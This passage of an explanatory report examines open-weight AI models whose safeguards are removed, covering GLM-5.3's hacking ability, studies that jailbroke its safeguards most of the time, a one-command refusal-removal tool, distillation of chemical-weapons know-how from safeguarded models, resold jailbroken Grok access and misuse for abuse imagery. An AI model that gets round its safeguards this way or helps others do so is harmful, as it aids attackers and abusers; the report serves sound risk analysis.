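OpenAI's reassuring result applied to one model in August 2025. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.2. By July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had rated it about equal overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025.

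The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same gap for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Before stalling, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. In OpenAI's earlier test, gpt-oss couldn't complete even the easier attacks without hints, though the results aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different networks. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder.

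Z.ai made a bigger advance with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026 and had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had considered five months earlier to be too dangerous to release publicly.

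*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 0%. An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

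Attackers can retry, so a success rate of about 12% is more dangerous than it may sound. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 72%. The true figure would vary from flaw to flaw, because some are much harder to exploit than others.

GLM-5.3's safeguards offered little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in such findings. However, less than two weeks earlier, CAISI had independently assessed the model's hacking abilities and ranked it first among open-weight models.

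Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, is also good at hacking, even though the company reduced that ability. So OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was too weak at hacking to be a serious danger can't be applied to the open models of December 2026. AISI warns that its results don't cover other abilities, so they don't show how much closer open models have come to providing dangerous help with biology.

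### Learning from a stronger model

An altered model can also gain ability from a model that still has its safeguards. In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues, a team that included researchers at Anthropic, trained open models without refusals on a stronger model's harmless answers about a related science. They then tested the open models on eight tasks concerning chemical weapons. They measured the improvement as a share of the original gap between the two models:

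$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}$$

Here $m(W)$ is the weaker model's score before training, $m(F)$ is its score after training, and $m(S)$ is the stronger model's score. Suppose the weaker model starts at 2 and the stronger one scores 4. If training raises the weaker model to 2.78, it has recovered 39% of the gap. The researchers found about the same recovery with a 70-billion-weight Llama model as the weaker model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger one.

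Two comparisons show that the stronger model mattered. Training on ordinary chemistry textbooks, or on answers the weaker model had written itself, helped little or lowered the scores. Training on answers from a newer Claude model helped more, with a gain equal to 71% of the original gap. The same open model can therefore become more dangerous as better closed models become available to learn from, even without a new release of weights.

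The closed model's safeguards still helped. In a direct comparison, training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on harmless answers recovered 33.7%. But Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the quality of written instructions, and nobody tried to follow them.

### How many altered models are there?

The security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). Lin, Li and colleagues looked for any model without working safeguards (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025). Stokel-Walker gives a simpler count of models whose labels indicated they had no safeguards (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

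| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original altered models published from January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Lin and colleagues | "Uncensored" models, including some that never had safeguards | 11,598 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with labels such as "uncensored", July 2026 | More than 6,500 |

Not all of the 11,598 models in the largest figure had been altered. They include Mistral's original 7-billion-weight base model, which never had refusals to remove and accounts for over 19 million downloads. 10a Labs' definition is closer to the normal meaning of "altered", but an AI model sorted the models and nobody checked its error rate. The study also left out private collections and several other websites.

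A tool released in late 2025 lets users alter a model with one command. After its release, the number of new altered models published each month, not counting compressed copies, rose from about 89 to about 338. Most publishers had released only one, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. These copies matter because they run on ordinary computers and remain available if the original disappears.

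Many of these models are too small to be very capable. The most common size is 3 to 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion and would need about 160 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight. Someone who wants help with a serious attack may therefore need expensive hardware or rented access to a model that runs on someone else's machines.

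### Paying for a model without refusals

Several businesses now sell such access. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes one that launched in September 2026. It rents out altered open-weight models, which it advertises for security testing and producing training data. Another service advertised on a hacking forum the same month. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found the service could generate malware.

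Customers can't always tell what they are paying for. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that a third service, marketed to cybercriminals as a chatbot without filters, was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. This matters for prevention because xAI can cut off resellers, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

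Altered models also appear in free software. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a website where people share code, that used or recommended them. It classified 411 of these (25%) as designed for malicious purposes such as fraud or malware. The rest had both legitimate and harmful uses, and the largest group was general chatbots.

Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available. The number of new programs began to rise in mid-2025, while a popular service was making altered models easier to install. The one-command removal tool didn't appear until several months later. This suggests that minor inconvenience stops some people, even though the methods for removing refusals are public.

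### What have people done with them?

The evidence of damage is strongest for sexual images. People can train an image model, or a small add-on for it, to produce a particular kind of picture or depict a particular person. In June 2026, the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting "nudification" tools, which create fake nude pictures of real people. The tools targeted a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American political figures. Such pictures can humiliate the person they show even if everyone knows they are fake.

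Offenders also use open models to create child sexual abuse material. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which the child safety expert Rebecca Portnoff counted more than 500 open models used for this, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Some offenders train models on existing abuse images, which also harms the children in them.

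Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025. The figures are strong evidence of a serious and growing problem, but they don't show how much of it open models caused. Closed models produce such material too, and nobody has traced all the reports to altered models. The rise may also partly reflect companies searching for the material more actively.

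The evidence that hackers use altered models is much better than the evidence that these models do damage. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums about models without safeguards. Experienced users there also taught beginners how to set up cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. This shows demand, but not that anyone broke into a computer, and malware written by a model built for that purpose may not work.

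GLM-5.3 is an early test of how quickly damage follows the release of a capable model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but victims may take longer than that to discover an intrusion and may never learn which tools the intruder used.

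The best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites Anthropic's reports on "vibe hacking" and on an AI-run espionage campaign. The attackers used Claude in both cases, and Anthropic could describe the attacks because they ran through its own service. An attacker who ran an altered model on their own computer would leave no record with a provider, so the public evidence probably understates the share of attacks that involve open models. Saxe makes the plausible forecast that private copies will help criminals with many parts of an attack at once.

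### Legitimate reasons to remove refusals

Many people want a model that doesn't refuse requests so they can use it for lawful work. Security testers, for example, have to write attack code to check whether their own systems are vulnerable, and a cautious model may refuse to help. Axios reported that Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a breach after American models refused. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

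Researchers need altered models too. Kaunismaa and colleagues downloaded publicly shared models that don't refuse requests for their own experiments, and Arditi and colleagues needed access to model weights to discover how refusal works. Andrew Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the availability of altered models.

Some refusals protect a government instead of the public. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and Wallace and colleagues list the result among the "uncensored" versions of open models. A method that removes safety training can therefore also remove political censorship. But the wish to remove political censorship probably explains only a minority of altered models. 10a Labs found that 57% of altered models were made from Western models, which have no Chinese censorship to remove,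 and that people seemed to choose Chinese models mainly because they were widely used.

The developer of the one-command removal tool calls all safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". The "answering machine" description is fair, but it leaves open whether people should share the altered model, since answers about malware help criminals as well as security testers.

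Open weights have benefits unrelated to removing refusals. AISI points out that users can run a model privately, adapt it and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Businesses that depended on Claude Fable 5 ran into this problem when it became unavailable for nearly three weeks in June. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues that open models keep a few companies from gaining too much power (*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, 2026).

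### Should a release be judged as if its safeguards were gone?

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it effectively assumed that the safeguards were gone. It argues in the model card that anyone assessing an open-weight release should test the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. AISI similarly finds that few safeguards still work once the weights are public.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its protections and let selected security companies use the model. It admitted that it couldn't control what people did to the model afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary measures with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

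OpenAI's assumption is sounder for the most serious harms. A capable attacker can alter GLM-5.3 for $1,200, and others can download the result for free. By 11 November, a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, someone was advertising an unrestricted version. What GLM-5.3 can do without safeguards therefore matters more than Anthropic's complaint that its safeguards were weak.

But safeguards affect how many people misuse a model. The security expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could alter models themselves, but that distributing altered models to everyone adds to the risk. 10a Labs' finding about easy installation supports this. Hugging Face has removed at least one version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, but has left similar models online. Because three accounts made half of the compressed copies, consistent enforcement might noticeably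 reduce the supply, though copies already on other websites would remain.

Even assuming that the safeguards are gone, whether a company should publish a model's weights depends heavily on what people can already use. GLM-5.3 gave everyone abilities that Anthropic had restricted to trusted organisations, so its release could provide substantial uplift. A model of equal ability released a month later would provide much less. Because the extra risk from a series of releases can add up, Wallace and colleagues recommend also judging each model's total risk.

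The people arguing about this have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and has made a deal to buy Hugging Face. Dario Amodei favours more caution, and his company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models.

Lawfare argues that the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals cannot succeed and that governments should concentrate on securing their computer systems. The narrowing gap between open and closed models supports this view, but it also makes delay valuable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 became available. Organisations still have to install the repairs, which can take months, so a two-week delay like Z.ai's gives them very little time.
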